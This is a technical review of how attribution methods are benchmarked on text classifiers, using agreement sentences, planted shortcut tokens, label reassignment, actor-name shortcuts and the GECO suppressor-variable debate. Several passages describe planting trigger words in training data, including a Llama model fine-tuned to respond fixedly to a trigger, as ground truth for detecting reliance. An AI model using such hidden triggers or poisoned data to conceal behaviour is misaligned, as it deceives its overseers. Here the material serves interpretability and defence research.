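| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.245 | 0.555 | 0.177 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.208 | 0.560 | 0.187 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.095 | 0.212 | 0.077 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.040 |

"Gradient" here means the L1 norm or the squared L2 norm, whichever did better. All the methods beat chance, but even AttnLRP puts about three quarters of its positive attribution on words other than the subject. Either the method is noisy or BERT uses those words.

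Some of them are useful evidence of whether the verb is singular or plural. BERT also reads the text after the verb, so in "The slogan on the posters is a lie" it can use "a lie" as evidence for a singular verb. Poerner and colleagues, who used an earlier agreement test, give the example "few if any events in history are", where "few" is a fair clue to the plural. The nouns between subject and verb can also affect the prediction. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) reports that after a singular subject, a plural noun in between lowers the surprisal of a wrong plural verb by 2.4 bits, which makes the wrong form about five times as probable. That experiment used GPT-type models, which read only from left to right, but if BERT behaves similarly, a faithful method should give "posters" a negative score. The share of positive attribution ignores negative scores,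 so it would penalize a norm, which can't be negative, but not a signed method.

Experimenters can test directly whether the subject determines the model's choice of verb. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses pairs such as "The song the ministers admire" and "The songs the ministers admire", which differ only in the number of the subject. If the model's preferred verb changes within a pair, the subject must have caused the change. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trains a tiny two-layer transformer on template sentences with no redundant clues. Cutting the attention link between subject and verb in one layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, some of the information passed through the other layer. Templates make the ground truth more reliable, but Arras and colleagues chose Wikipedia sentences because templates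 are short and artificial.

An experimenter can mark the wrong word even when the grammatical rule is clear. An earlier benchmark used the first subject in each sentence, which may belong to a different verb when the sentence has several clauses. For the method ALTI-Logit on GPT-2, its developers reported a mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the subject's rank) of about 0.60. Arras and colleagues got 0.81 with the corrected subjects. Without the correction, the lower score would have looked like a weakness of the method.

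The rankings also change with the model and the task. The gradient ties for first on the smaller BERT by the top-two measure, but on a small Llama 3 model it scores 0.283, barely above the 0.241 of random scores. LIMSSE, which did well on hybrid documents, put its highest score on the subject in only 62% to 67% of Poerner and colleagues' agreement sentences. Always choosing the word just before the verb would have done as well. LIMSSE samples stretches of at most six words, so it can't connect a verb to a subject further away.

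The agreement results are hard to apply to text classifiers. BERT chooses between two verb forms much as a classifier chooses between two labels, but it does so with its pre-training head, at the position of the missing word. A sentiment classifier has a new head applied at the classification token, and fine-tuning has usually changed the layers below it. The evidence for a sentiment label may also be spread over dozens of words, none of which determines the label alone.

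## Planting words that decide the label

An experimenter who can't find texts with the evidence in a known place can insert an invented word into some of the training texts, make the label depend on it, and train a classifier on them. If the classifier then uses the planted word to label new texts, a correct attribution has to highlight that word, whether or not a person would consider it relevant. Sarpong and Commey value this design because it supplies ground truth about what the model relies on, which human rationales alone can't provide.

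The idea grew out of data staining. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) uses it as a sanity check on a task with pairs of sentences. A marker word at the start of the second sentence points to one of the labels, and the explanation should pick out that marker. The marker was masked in 10% of the training examples so that the classifier would be familiar with texts where it is hidden. Bastings and colleagues object that the original version of data staining covered only single-word shortcuts, left out gradient methods and gave no strong guarantee that the stain was the model's most important clue. Their own protocol is meant to fill these gaps.

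### The protocol

Bastings and colleagues proceed in six steps:

1. They choose a type of shortcut, such as a single token that determines the label.
2. They draw texts at random from a real dataset, insert the shortcut tokens at random positions, and set the label by the shortcut, whatever the text says. These synthetic examples make the dataset 20% larger. They also build a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
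3. They train one classifier on the mixed data and another, of the same architecture, on the original data alone.
4. They check on the all-shortcut test set that the classifier trained on mixed data has learned the shortcut and that the other one can't guess the labels.
5. They run every attribution method and rank the tokens of each text by score.
6. They compare the top of each ranking with the planted tokens, using precision at *k* and mean rank.

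Bastings and colleagues demonstrate this with two nonsense tokens, "zeroa" and "onea", which they add to BERT's vocabulary. The three types of shortcut use these tokens as follows.

| Shortcut | Rule | Tokens to find |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | "zeroa" means label 0, "onea" means label 1 | 1 |
| Token in context | the same, but only if a further token, "contoken", is also in the text | 2 |
| Ordered pair | both tokens are in the text, and the one that comes first sets the label | 2 |

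Under the ordered-pair rule, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets label 0 (negative), although it praises the movie. The two-token rules imitate real shortcuts such as the rating "3 out of 10", where the 3 means little alone and the order of the numbers matters.

With the two-token shortcuts, the experimenters also insert one of the tokens alone into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so "A charming and zeroa fun movie" stays positive. These decoys force the classifier to learn the whole rule and make it less likely to treat any text with a nonsense token as a special case.

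In the step 4 check, the BERT classifiers trained on mixed data averaged 99.91% accuracy on the nine all-shortcut test sets (three datasets with three shortcuts each) and never scored below 99.7%. The classifiers trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance, so the rest of the text doesn't predict the label. Learning the shortcut reduced accuracy on ordinary test texts by only 0.6 percentage points on one dataset and 0.2 on the other two.

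The ordinary texts in the mix also force the classifier to use both tokens. If every text contained either "zeroa" or "onea", the classifier could check only for "onea" and predict label 0 whenever it was absent, so marking "zeroa" as the ground truth would be wrong. In the mixed data, texts with neither token keep their natural labels, so the absence of "onea" is not enough to predict label 0.

In about half of the synthetic texts, the planted label matches the label the text would have had anyway, so the classifier might give the same answer without the shortcut. Bastings and colleagues therefore also tried test sets in which the shortcut always reverses the original label, and the results were very similar. Other words may still shift the output slightly, but the protocol only requires the planted tokens to rank first, not to receive all of the score.

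### Results on BERT

The three datasets are SST2 (sentences from film reviews, about 20 tokens long), IMDB (film reviews about ten times longer) and Toxicity (Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic). The table gives precision at *k*, where *k* is the number of planted tokens. The gradient-based methods explain the logit, integrated gradients uses 100 steps, and LIME replaces removed words with the unknown-word token. The random scores come from the same test on an LSTM.

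| Method | SST2: single | context | pair | IMDB: single | context | pair | Toxicity: single | context | pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 or L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
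| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Random scores | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The norm of the plain gradient is one of the simplest methods and one of those that need the least compute. It scores best in almost every column and is never more than 0.01 behind the best. Its weakest result is 0.87, on long reviews with a context token. Its mean rank there still rounds to 2, so a token that missed the top two was usually third or fourth. LIME's mean rank on the same reviews is 97. A developer reading down LIME's list would often find one planted token immediately and the other only after going through much of the review.

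LIME does as well as the gradient norm when there is only one token to find, so a test with only single-token shortcuts would not have shown a difference between them. On the toxic comments, LIME's precision drops from 1.00 for a single token to 0.59 for a token in context, which means it usually finds one of the two tokens.

Each figure comes from one run and one saved model, but the gradient norm's lead over the gradient mean is very unlikely to be noise. The lead is at least 0.49 in all nine columns, and each column comes from a separately trained classifier.

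### What the settings change

Bastings and colleagues ran most methods in several versions. Averaging each version's precision over the nine tests shows how much a method's precision depends on choices that results tables often omit.

| Method | Setting | Mean of the nine precisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | L1 or L2 norm | 0.98 |
| | mean | 0.42 |
| Integrated gradients, 100 steps | logit, mask baseline | 0.65 |
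| | logit, zero baseline | 0.44 |
| | probability, mask baseline | 0.43 |
| | logit, padding baseline | 0.36 |
| | probability, padding baseline | 0.27 |
| LIME | unknown-word token, 100 copies | 0.68 |
| | unknown-word token, 1,000 copies | 0.82 |
| | unknown-word token, 3,000 copies | 0.83 |
| | mask token, 3,000 copies | 0.78 |
| | words deleted, 3,000 copies | 0.76 |

Changing the baseline and the output changes the score for integrated gradients from 0.27 to 0.65, a larger difference than the gap between the best versions of integrated gradients and LIME. A developer would therefore learn little from reading that integrated gradients did well or badly without knowing which baseline and output were used.

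The gradient's mean seems to do poorly largely because it often gets the sign wrong. On long reviews with one planted token, it ranks that token first in 41% of texts, which random scores almost never do. Yet the token's mean rank is 132, slightly worse than the 120 of random scores. In the other texts, the token must therefore rank around 220 on average, close to the bottom of reviews of roughly 240 tokens. Gradient × input shows the same pattern on short sentences, with a precision of 0.29 but a mean rank of 17, against 11 for random scores. Both methods apparently give the planted token an extreme score but often with the wrong sign. Ranking tokens by absolute value would probably have improved both considerably.

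Gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline have identical precision in all nine tests, probably because BERT normalises the embedding vectors before the first attention layer. Shrinking all the vectors towards zero therefore hardly changes what the attention layers receive, and integrated gradients gets much the same information at every step along the path. Both methods may be ranking tokens by the small effects that remain after normalisation. A path that starts from the mask token's vectors does change the direction of the embedding vectors, which may be why the mask-token baseline works better.

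Taking 1,000 steps instead of 100 makes little difference to integrated gradients, except on the context shortcut when the scores explain the probability and the baseline is the mask token. In that case, precision rises from 0.37 to 0.48 on the short sentences and from 0.34 to 0.47 on the long reviews.

More copies improve LIME's score a lot at first. On toxic comments with a single planted token, it scores 0.67 with 100 copies and 0.98 with 1,000, but 3,000 copies add only another 0.02. The choice of replacement for removed words matters most for the context shortcut on short sentences, where the score is 0.88 with the unknown-word token, 0.62 with the mask token and 0.63 with deletion. On IMDB's ordered pairs, however, deletion scores slightly higher than either token.

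None of these rankings holds for an LSTM, where gradient × input finds every planted token in all three datasets, while the gradient's L2 norm finds only 37% of them in the toxic comments. With two planted tokens, the norm's precision is close to 0.5 throughout. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy.

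The choice of setting can also make a whole family of methods look useless. Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted single tokens in SST2 at about the same time and got a precision of only 12–13%. Bastings and colleagues put this down to the Pezeshkpour group's use of the mean for both the gradient and integrated gradients.

### Making the planted word necessary

High accuracy doesn't always prove that a classifier uses the planted word. Suppose an experimenter adds a word to every positive review and leaves the labels alone. The praise in the reviews still predicts the label, so a classifier could do well while ignoring the added word. Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in an earlier test on pictures of dogs and birds. Its designers assumed that the classifier relied on the planted backgrounds, but a model trained on the same data was also highly accurate on the animals alone.

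Their remedy is to reassign the labels before planting anything. In a dataset with two labels, each text keeps its label with probability *r* and gets the opposite one otherwise. The expected accuracy of any classifier that ignores the planted feature is then at most

*p*\* = max(*r*, 1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.7, even a perfect classifier can be right at most 70% of the time using only the original text. With *r* = 0.2, the limit is 80%, because the classifier can learn to give the opposite answer. With *r* = 0.5, the original text doesn't help predict the label, so the limit is 50%. The experimenter then plants a feature that matches the new labels. If a classifier beats the limit, it must be using that feature.

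A classifier could beat the limit by luck on a small test set. With *r* = 0.5, it has about a 3% chance of getting at least 60 of 100 texts right without the planted feature. Its chance of getting at least 600 of 1,000 right is below one in a billion.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to 12,000 beer reviews. They gave each review a random label, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. The ground truth is all the articles in both sets of reviews, because a classifier might recognise a negative review by its lack of "the", in which case an attribution method should highlight the places where "the" could have been.

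Their classifier was a recurrent network (a bidirectional LSTM) with an attention layer on top. It labelled more than 97% of the reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely above their 7.9% share of the words. The articles in a review are interchangeable as evidence, but that doesn't explain the low figure, because attention on any one of them would have counted in full. A more likely reason is that the LSTM passes information from word to word before the attention layer is applied. The vector at "beer" in "the beer" can therefore encode that the article was "the", so attention to "beer" would be enough to predict the label.

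In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, while those in the other half were all changed to a randomly chosen article. One classifier with the label-matching articles in the first half gave them nearly all its attention, which suggested that attention could identify the words that decide the label. But over that run and ten more, those articles received an average of only 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points, although every run had an accuracy above 97%. Single-run results in general therefore call for caution, although gradients on a fine-tuned BERT may well vary less than attention in an LSTM.

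Label reassignment can also produce cases in which the planted feature shares the credit with the original text. For a perfect classifier, Zhou and colleagues apply SHAP's rule to accuracy instead of to the output for one text. The planted feature alone gives an accuracy of 1, neither source gives 0.5, both together give 1, and the original text alone gives at most *r*. The planted feature's average gain is then at least

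½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − *r*)] = ½(1.5 − *r*)

The features share a total gain of 0.5, so the planted feature should get at least 1.5 − *r* of it, or 80% when *r* = 0.7. This was tested only on images. SHAP's attribution to a planted watermark declined as expected as *r* increased, but its attribution to other kinds of change, such as blurring, did not.

Bastings and colleagues also break the link between text and label, but only in their synthetic examples. Their classifier still learns to judge films, so it is closer to one a developer might use. A classifier trained on fully random labels is less realistic, but it has nothing to learn except the planted feature, which justifies the stricter requirement that nearly all of the attribution should fall on that feature. Zhou and colleagues suggest that, before explaining a real model, developers train such a classifier, which is certain to use the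 planted feature, and check that their chosen attribution method highlights that feature.

### Fainter shortcuts and newer models

Later experiments weaken the shortcut or move the test to other models. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) uses GPT-2 rather than BERT as the classifier, and the names of real actors in IMDB reviews as the shortcuts. One actor appears only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. The names occur in just 0.3% of the training reviews, whereas about one example in six is synthetic in Bastings and colleagues' data.

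Eshuijs and colleagues measure the effect by swapping actors' names in test reviews. The classifier labels 84% of positive reviews correctly with their original actor, but only 54% when the "bad" actor replaces that name. For negative reviews, swapping in the "good" actor lowers accuracy from 70% to 33%. The average loss is 33 points. When the names appear in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier mislabels every review with a misleading actor. Even a name that appears in 0.1% of the training reviews and matches the label only 80% of the time lowers accuracy by 4 points.

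The ground truth is weaker here as well. At a frequency of 0.3%, about half of the positive reviews are still classified as positive when they contain the bad actor's name, so the name matters but doesn't always decide the label. A good attribution method therefore need not rank it first. Eshuijs and colleagues instead put either the bad actor's name or a random one into the same review, and test whether the method gives the bad actor's name the higher score.

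LIME separated the two kinds of names better than integrated gradients did. A new method, Head-based Token Attribution, matched LIME on ROC-AUC and left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. It looks at the last position in the text, where GPT-2 makes its prediction, and selects the attention heads whose output strongly favours one label. The score of token *i* is

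*s*ᵢ = Σₕ *A*ₕ(*i*) · *LD*(*x*ᵢ*W*ₕ)

where the sum runs over the selected heads, *A*ₕ(*i*) is the head's attention weight on the token, *x*ᵢ is the token's vector just before that layer, and *W*ₕ is the matrix with which the head transforms it. *LD* measures how far the result pushes the output towards one label and away from the other. Unlike plain attention weights, the method takes into account what the head reads from the token as well as how much it attends to it. It also needs only one forward pass, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

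The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because Eshuijs and colleagues designed it after learning how GPT-2 processes these same names. They confirmed that the selected heads matter by switching them off, which cut the loss caused by misleading names from 30 points to 6. But they point out that a full stop may collect information from its whole sentence, and the method would then highlight the full stop. They also didn't test the gradient norm, the best method on BERT, so their results don't show whether it works for faint shortcuts.

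Even an obvious planted word can be hard for attribution methods to find if the model hasn't learned it firmly. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama 3.2 chat model to give one fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. They made two versions. The second obeys the trigger more reliably but is worse at other tasks. The table shows how much of the attribution falls on the trigger. These values can be negative because the measure keeps the signs of the scores.

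| Method | Ordinary version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, but their scores are far lower for the ordinary version. Someone who saw only those scores might conclude that every method fails. Bastings and colleagues' protocol includes an accuracy check for this reason, because a low score counts against a method only if the model really follows the planted rule. The perfect score for removing single tokens is less impressive than it looks. A single trigger word switches the response on or off, so removing it is an ideal test, and no other word in the text can take its place.

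Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, uses planted markers to follow a classifier through training. He puts a marker for the label in front of 80% of the training texts and fine-tunes two small relatives of BERT for five rounds. After each round, he measures the share of absolute gradient × input that falls on the marker. The share peaks around the third round. Accuracy on texts without markers remains high, but it is lower than with normal training. On a question-answering task, one model's best result falls from 88.9% to 84.6%. Dhayalkar assumes that gradient × input tracks the model's reliance on the marker and doesn't test other methods. Taking absolute values should protect his measurements from the sign errors that seem to affect this method on BERT.

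### Are invented tokens too easy to find?

Unlike most natural cues, a nonsense token occurs nowhere else in the language, has only one use and always follows its rule. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024, not the team that reassigned labels) call shortcuts made by appending letters or words "unrealistically explicit". They plant subtler ones and measure BERT's accuracy on texts that follow the training pattern and on texts that reverse it. The table gives their results for short texts labelled with one of four emotions, from neutral to excitement.

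| Shortcut | Pattern as in training | Pattern reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The word "honestly" | 91% | 20% |
| Any of 15 phrases that mean "honestly" | 91% | 50% |
| Mention of a country rather than a city | 92% | 34% |
| Formal rather than casual style | 89% | 30% |
| Shakespeare's style rather than Hemingway's | 74% | 19% |

BERT learns all of these, but they are much harder to turn into ground truth. "Honestly" never appears in neutral texts and always appears in excited ones, so its absence is a clue to "neutral", but an attribution method can't highlight an absent word. A formal style is spread over word choice and sentence structure, so no experimenter could list the words a correct attribution must highlight. Partly for this reason, Bastings and colleagues restrict their claims to shortcuts made of particular words, and say that others would have to repeat the protocol for shortcuts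 based on syntax or on overlap between two texts.

When a cue consists of particular words that occur naturally in the data, nobody knows how much the model uses it in a given text. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, studied film reviews that contain a numerical rating. A rating was among the five highest-scoring tokens in 64% of reviews for the gradient and 78% for integrated gradients, compared with 1.7% for random scores. The first two figures are well below the gradient norm's near-perfect results on nonsense tokens.

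The cue is also weaker. BERT changed its prediction in only 9% of the reviews when the experimenters removed the rating, and in 38% when they replaced it with the most misleading rating possible. In many of the other reviews, the prose may have been enough to determine the label, so ranking the rating sixth may have been correct. The lower scores could therefore reflect worse attributions, a less important cue or both. If Bastings and colleagues are right about how Pezeshkpour and colleagues reduced the gradient to one number, the comparison also used the weaker version of the gradient method.

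People find ordinary words harder to spot, too. In a small study with nine graduate students, Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted common adjectives, first names or pronouns in film reviews so that these words determined the training labels. Each participant did three tasks, each with a different attribution method and type of planted word. In each task, they saw ten misclassified reviews and tried to name the planted words. They succeeded 31.6% of the time with highlights from integrated gradients, and 47.0% of the time with a method that highlights words in the most influential training examples. People would probably notice a nonsense token at once, so success in the protocol doesn't guarantee that a developer will notice a natural shortcut among the highlights.

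Starting with cues the model has learned by itself can give more realistic ground truth. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) use a language model to propose surface patterns in the training texts, written as small programs, and keep those statistically linked to a label. Another language model then rewrites texts to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning. If the label's probability falls reliably, the classifier was using the pattern. On a sentence-pair task, this test confirmed nine of ten candidates for BERT but only six for RoBERTa trained on the same data. On film-review sentiment, it confirmed none.

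The difference between the two models shows why a link in the data doesn't establish what a classifier uses. Ravuru and Srivastava don't test attribution methods, but their confirmed patterns could serve as ground truth when they consist of particular words. Some patterns, such as the overlap between two sentences, don't consist of particular words. The results would also be harder to interpret than with planted tokens, because a confirmed pattern only has to shift the probability, not decide the label.

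The objection therefore gives more reason to doubt the successes in Bastings and colleagues' tests than the failures. A method that misses a token that fully decides the label is unlikely to be reliable on weaker cues, but finding such a token is only the easiest version of the test. The failures also need some caution, because a nonsense token has no pre-trained vector. Its embedding comes entirely from training on the modified data and may be unusual in length or direction. Gradient × input and integrated gradients both multiply by a factor that contains this vector, so they might do better on ordinary words.

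Bastings and colleagues mention a simple way to test whether the result holds for ordinary words, which is to plant an existing word such as "not" after making sure that it never appears with the wrong label. None of the later experiments with ordinary words compares the gradient norm with LIME and integrated gradients on BERT. For now, the norm's precision of 0.87 to 1.00 is good evidence for using it to check a BERT classifier for simple word shortcuts, as Bastings and colleagues recommend. It is weaker evidence for a general ranking of methods, and the order changes on the gendered sentences of Wilming and colleagues, which contain no invented words.

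## Words associated with the label: the GECO sentences

An experimenter can also control which words predict the label without changing the vocabulary. Wilming and colleagues do this in GECO, the dataset behind *GECOBench*. The ground truth is the set of gender words that distinguish the female, male and non-binary versions of a sentence. Unlike Bastings and colleagues with their planted tokens, they don't first establish that the classifier depends on these words. Their test measures how much of the attribution falls on words that carry information about the label, whether or not the classifier uses them.

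### The statistical association property

The rule behind the test is the statistical association property. An attribution method has this property if it gives importance to a feature *X*ⱼ only when the feature and the label *Y* are statistically dependent:

*X*ⱼ gets importance ⇒ *p*(*x*ⱼ, *y*) ≠ *p*(*x*ⱼ) · *p*(*y*) for at least one pair of values

A method may highlight a feature only if knowing that feature changes the probability of some label. Suppose half of all film reviews are positive. If 90% of reviews containing "superb" are positive, a method may highlight "superb". If exactly half of reviews containing "Tuesday" are positive, any score for "Tuesday" clearly different from zero is a mistake.

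Under the rule, a method may assign importance only to words associated with the label, but it doesn't have to assign importance to all of them. A classifier may ignore "superb" because it has enough other clues, in which case zero is the correct score for that word. Even a method that gave every word a zero would satisfy the rule, so Haufe and colleagues call the rule necessary but not sufficient.

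Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, proposed the rule because of how people read explanations. If a method highlights a brain region in a model that predicts a neurological disease, readers will discuss that region as a correlate of the disease, or even a cause. The rule also lets experimenters establish ground truth by generating data in which they know which features depend on the label. A method may then highlight only those features.

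### Suppressor variables

A feature can help a classifier without having any association with the label. Take a label *y* that is 1 or −1 equally often, and two features. One contains the label plus some noise *n*, and the other contains the noise alone:

*x*₁ = *y* + *n*, *x*₂ = *n*

The best classifier subtracts the second feature from the first, because *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *y* + *n* − *n* = *y*. If the noise is −2, 0 or 2 equally often, there are six equally likely cases.

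| *y* | *n* | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Every value of *x*₂ occurs once with each label, so a classifier that has only *x*₂ can do no better than chance. A classifier that has only *x*₁ can reach 67% accuracy, because *x*₁ determines the label when it is 3 or −3 but gives no information about the label when it is 1 or −1. With both features, a classifier can be right every time. Statisticians call a feature like *x*₂ a suppressor variable.

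Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which age is a suppressor. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, however, so a model can diagnose the disease better if it corrects for the patient's age.

A word could play a similar role in a text. Suppose a classifier must determine the gender of a sentence's subject, and it starts by counting the female words. "Aunt" raises the count whoever the subject is, so the classifier will do better if it subtracts the effect of "Aunt". "Aunt" would then affect the output even though it has no association with the label.

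Most attribution methods assign importance to suppressors. The table shows the scores for the first of the six cases, where *x*₁ = −1, *x*₂ = −2 and the output is 1.

| Method | *x*₁ | *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient × input, or integrated gradients with a zero baseline | −1 | 2 |
| SHAP, treating the features as independent | −1 | 2 |
| SHAP, accounting for correlations | 0.5 | 0.5 |
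| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

Gradient × input, integrated gradients and ordinary SHAP give all the credit to pure noise and make the only informative feature appear to count against the label. The SHAP variant that accounts for correlations, which Chen and colleagues describe as true to the data, still gives the noise half the credit. Here *x*₁ alone does not determine the label, but *x*₁ and *x*₂ together do, so *x*₂ receives the whole output when it is added second and nothing when it is added first. A method can therefore be true to the data in Chen and colleagues' sense without satisfying the statistical association property.

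Pattern, the method in the last row, computes the covariance between each feature and the model's output. The output equals *y*, which has a covariance of 1 with *x*₁ and 0 with *x*₂.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived such scores for a more general version with normally distributed noise. The best classifier's weights then have the ratio

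*w*₂ / *w*₁ = −*c* · *s*₁ / *s*₂

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the two features and *c* is its correlation between them. If *x*₂ records the same noise as *x*₁ but at half the size, the classifier has to double it before subtracting, and the uninformative feature gets twice the weight of the informative one. A developer who looked only at the highest-scoring feature would therefore pick the wrong one.

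The same analysis found that LIME gives importance to the suppressor too. The few methods that gave it none, including Pattern, all use both the model and statistics of the training data.

Deletion tests don't detect the problem. Setting *x*₂ to zero in the six cases lowers the classifier's accuracy from 100% to 67%, so *x*₂ appears important under the test, and any method that highlights it scores better.

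The 2021 study tested the methods on artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels. The two left corners contained the information about the label, and a strong noise pattern covered the two upper corners, so the upper right corner had noise but no information. When the signal was strongest, linear classifiers were almost always right. The study scored each method on how well it ranked informative pixels above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Pattern came close to 1, but LIME stayed around 0.6. Some methods, including one form of LRP, gave the upper right corner more importance than the lower left, which had signal but no noise pattern.

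These images contain strong suppressors by design. Wilming, Budding and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors affect explanations in practice, and that the effect may differ a lot between applications. Real suppressors also don't always have exactly zero association with the label. If *x*₂ also contained a little information about *y*, the property would allow a method to give it any score, even though its main use would still be to cancel noise.

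### Should an explanation show a suppressor?

Haufe and colleagues hold that highlighting a suppressor misleads people. A doctor who sees that a model's diagnosis depends on age may conclude that age is a risk factor for the disease, or may reject a good model because they know that age isn't one. In hiring, a highlight on a protected attribute such as sex looks the same whether the model uses the attribute to discriminate or to remove its influence from another feature, such as a test score.

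They also question what it means for a model to use a feature. In the six cases above, the output depends only on the label. When the noise rises from 0 to 2, both features rise by 2 and the output stays the same. The output would change only if someone altered *x*₂ while holding *x*₁ fixed, which can produce combinations that never occur in the data, such as *x*₁ = 3 with *x*₂ = −2. A method that tests such combinations describes the formula correctly, but it doesn't show how the output varies on the inputs the model receives.

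Miró-Nicolau and colleagues take the opposite view of what a benchmark should reward. For them, the correct score of a feature is the change in the model's output when an experimenter removes it:

*g*ⱼ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without feature *j*)

In the first of the six cases, the output is 1 with *x*₂ and −1 when *x*₂ is set to zero, so the correct score under their definition is 2. Under the statistical association property, only a score of zero is correct.

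*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) gives a reason for wanting attributions that describe how the model behaves. It considers a user who wants to know how the output would respond to a small change in one feature from its present value, for instance to find out whether a model is sensitive to a spurious feature. If *x*₂ rises by 1 and *x*₁ stays the same, the output falls by 1, so a score of zero for *x*₂ would wrongly lead this user to think the output doesn't change.

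A developer who saw a zero for *x*₂ and removed that feature to save money would reduce the classifier's accuracy to 67%. The classifier's dependence on *x*₂ also matters if the relationship between the features changes. For example, a diagnostic model that corrects for age may make mistakes in a country where blood pressure rises less with age, and nobody would anticipate this from an explanation that left age out.

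Haufe and colleagues argue that someone who knows every feature a model uses still may not know what each one is for, though they grant that a developer may want the full list to prune the other features. The weights 1 and −1 cancel noise when the two features share it, but if the features were independent, the same weights would combine two separate pieces of evidence. Understanding the weights therefore requires knowing about the data.

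Each side is right about its own question, and the problem comes from using one number to answer both. Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest keeping the features that an attribution method highlights only if they are also associated with the label. In the example, this would keep *x*₁ and drop *x*₂. Showing the highlighted features and the label-associated features side by side would probably be more useful. Readers could then see which features the model uses despite their having no association with the label, and investigate them.

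The dispute is still open. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) calls it a well-known tension, and avoids it only because its method estimates scores from data and predictions without querying the model. Wilming and colleagues don't expect any method to be perfect on GECO, because agreement with the data is only one purpose of an explanation. The highest scores on GECO go to a variant of Pattern that computes the covariance between words and labels and ignores the classifier. A low score is therefore evidence that a method highlights words with no link to the label, but it isn't, on its own, evidence that the method misdescribes the classifier.

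### The trouble with "not good"

The property looks at one feature at a time, and this causes difficulties with language. Take a dataset of four equally frequent texts.

| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| good | positive |
| not good | negative |
| bad | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Two of the four texts are positive. The words "good", "bad" and "not" each appear in one positive text and one negative text. No single word changes the probability of either label, so under the property, none of them can count as important. The ground truth is therefore empty, and every attribution method gets a mass accuracy of zero. Yet a classifier can label all four texts correctly, but only by using the words.

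This assumes that the feature is the presence of a word anywhere in the text. If the feature were a word in a particular position, "good" in the first position would always indicate a positive label. Openings of different lengths, such as "It was" or "I thought the film was", would make that clue much weaker.

Exact balance is rare in real text, but the problem remains without it. Suppose "good" and "bad" on their own are three times as common as "not good" and "not bad".

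| Word | Texts out of 8 that contain it | Positive texts among them | Associated with the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 4 | 3 | yes |
| bad | 4 | 1 | yes |
| not | 2 | 1 | no |

For the text "not good", the ground truth is now "good" alone, although "good" usually indicates a positive text and this one is negative. A method that highlights only "good" gets a mass accuracy of 1, while one that highlights only "not", the word that makes the text negative, gets 0. If people wrote "not good" more often than "not bad", "not" would become associated with the negative label and be included in the ground truth, even though its effect on the meaning of each text would not change.

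The ordered-pair shortcut in Bastings and colleagues' protocol is the same kind of case. Both tokens appear in every shortcut text, so among those texts the presence of either one does not help predict the label. On a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative texts, the property would mark neither token, and the gradient norm would get no credit for finding nearly all of them. On the toxic comments, however, both tokens would probably count as associated. Only 9% of the original comments are toxic, compared with about half of the shortcut texts, so either token makes the toxic label more likely regardless of order.

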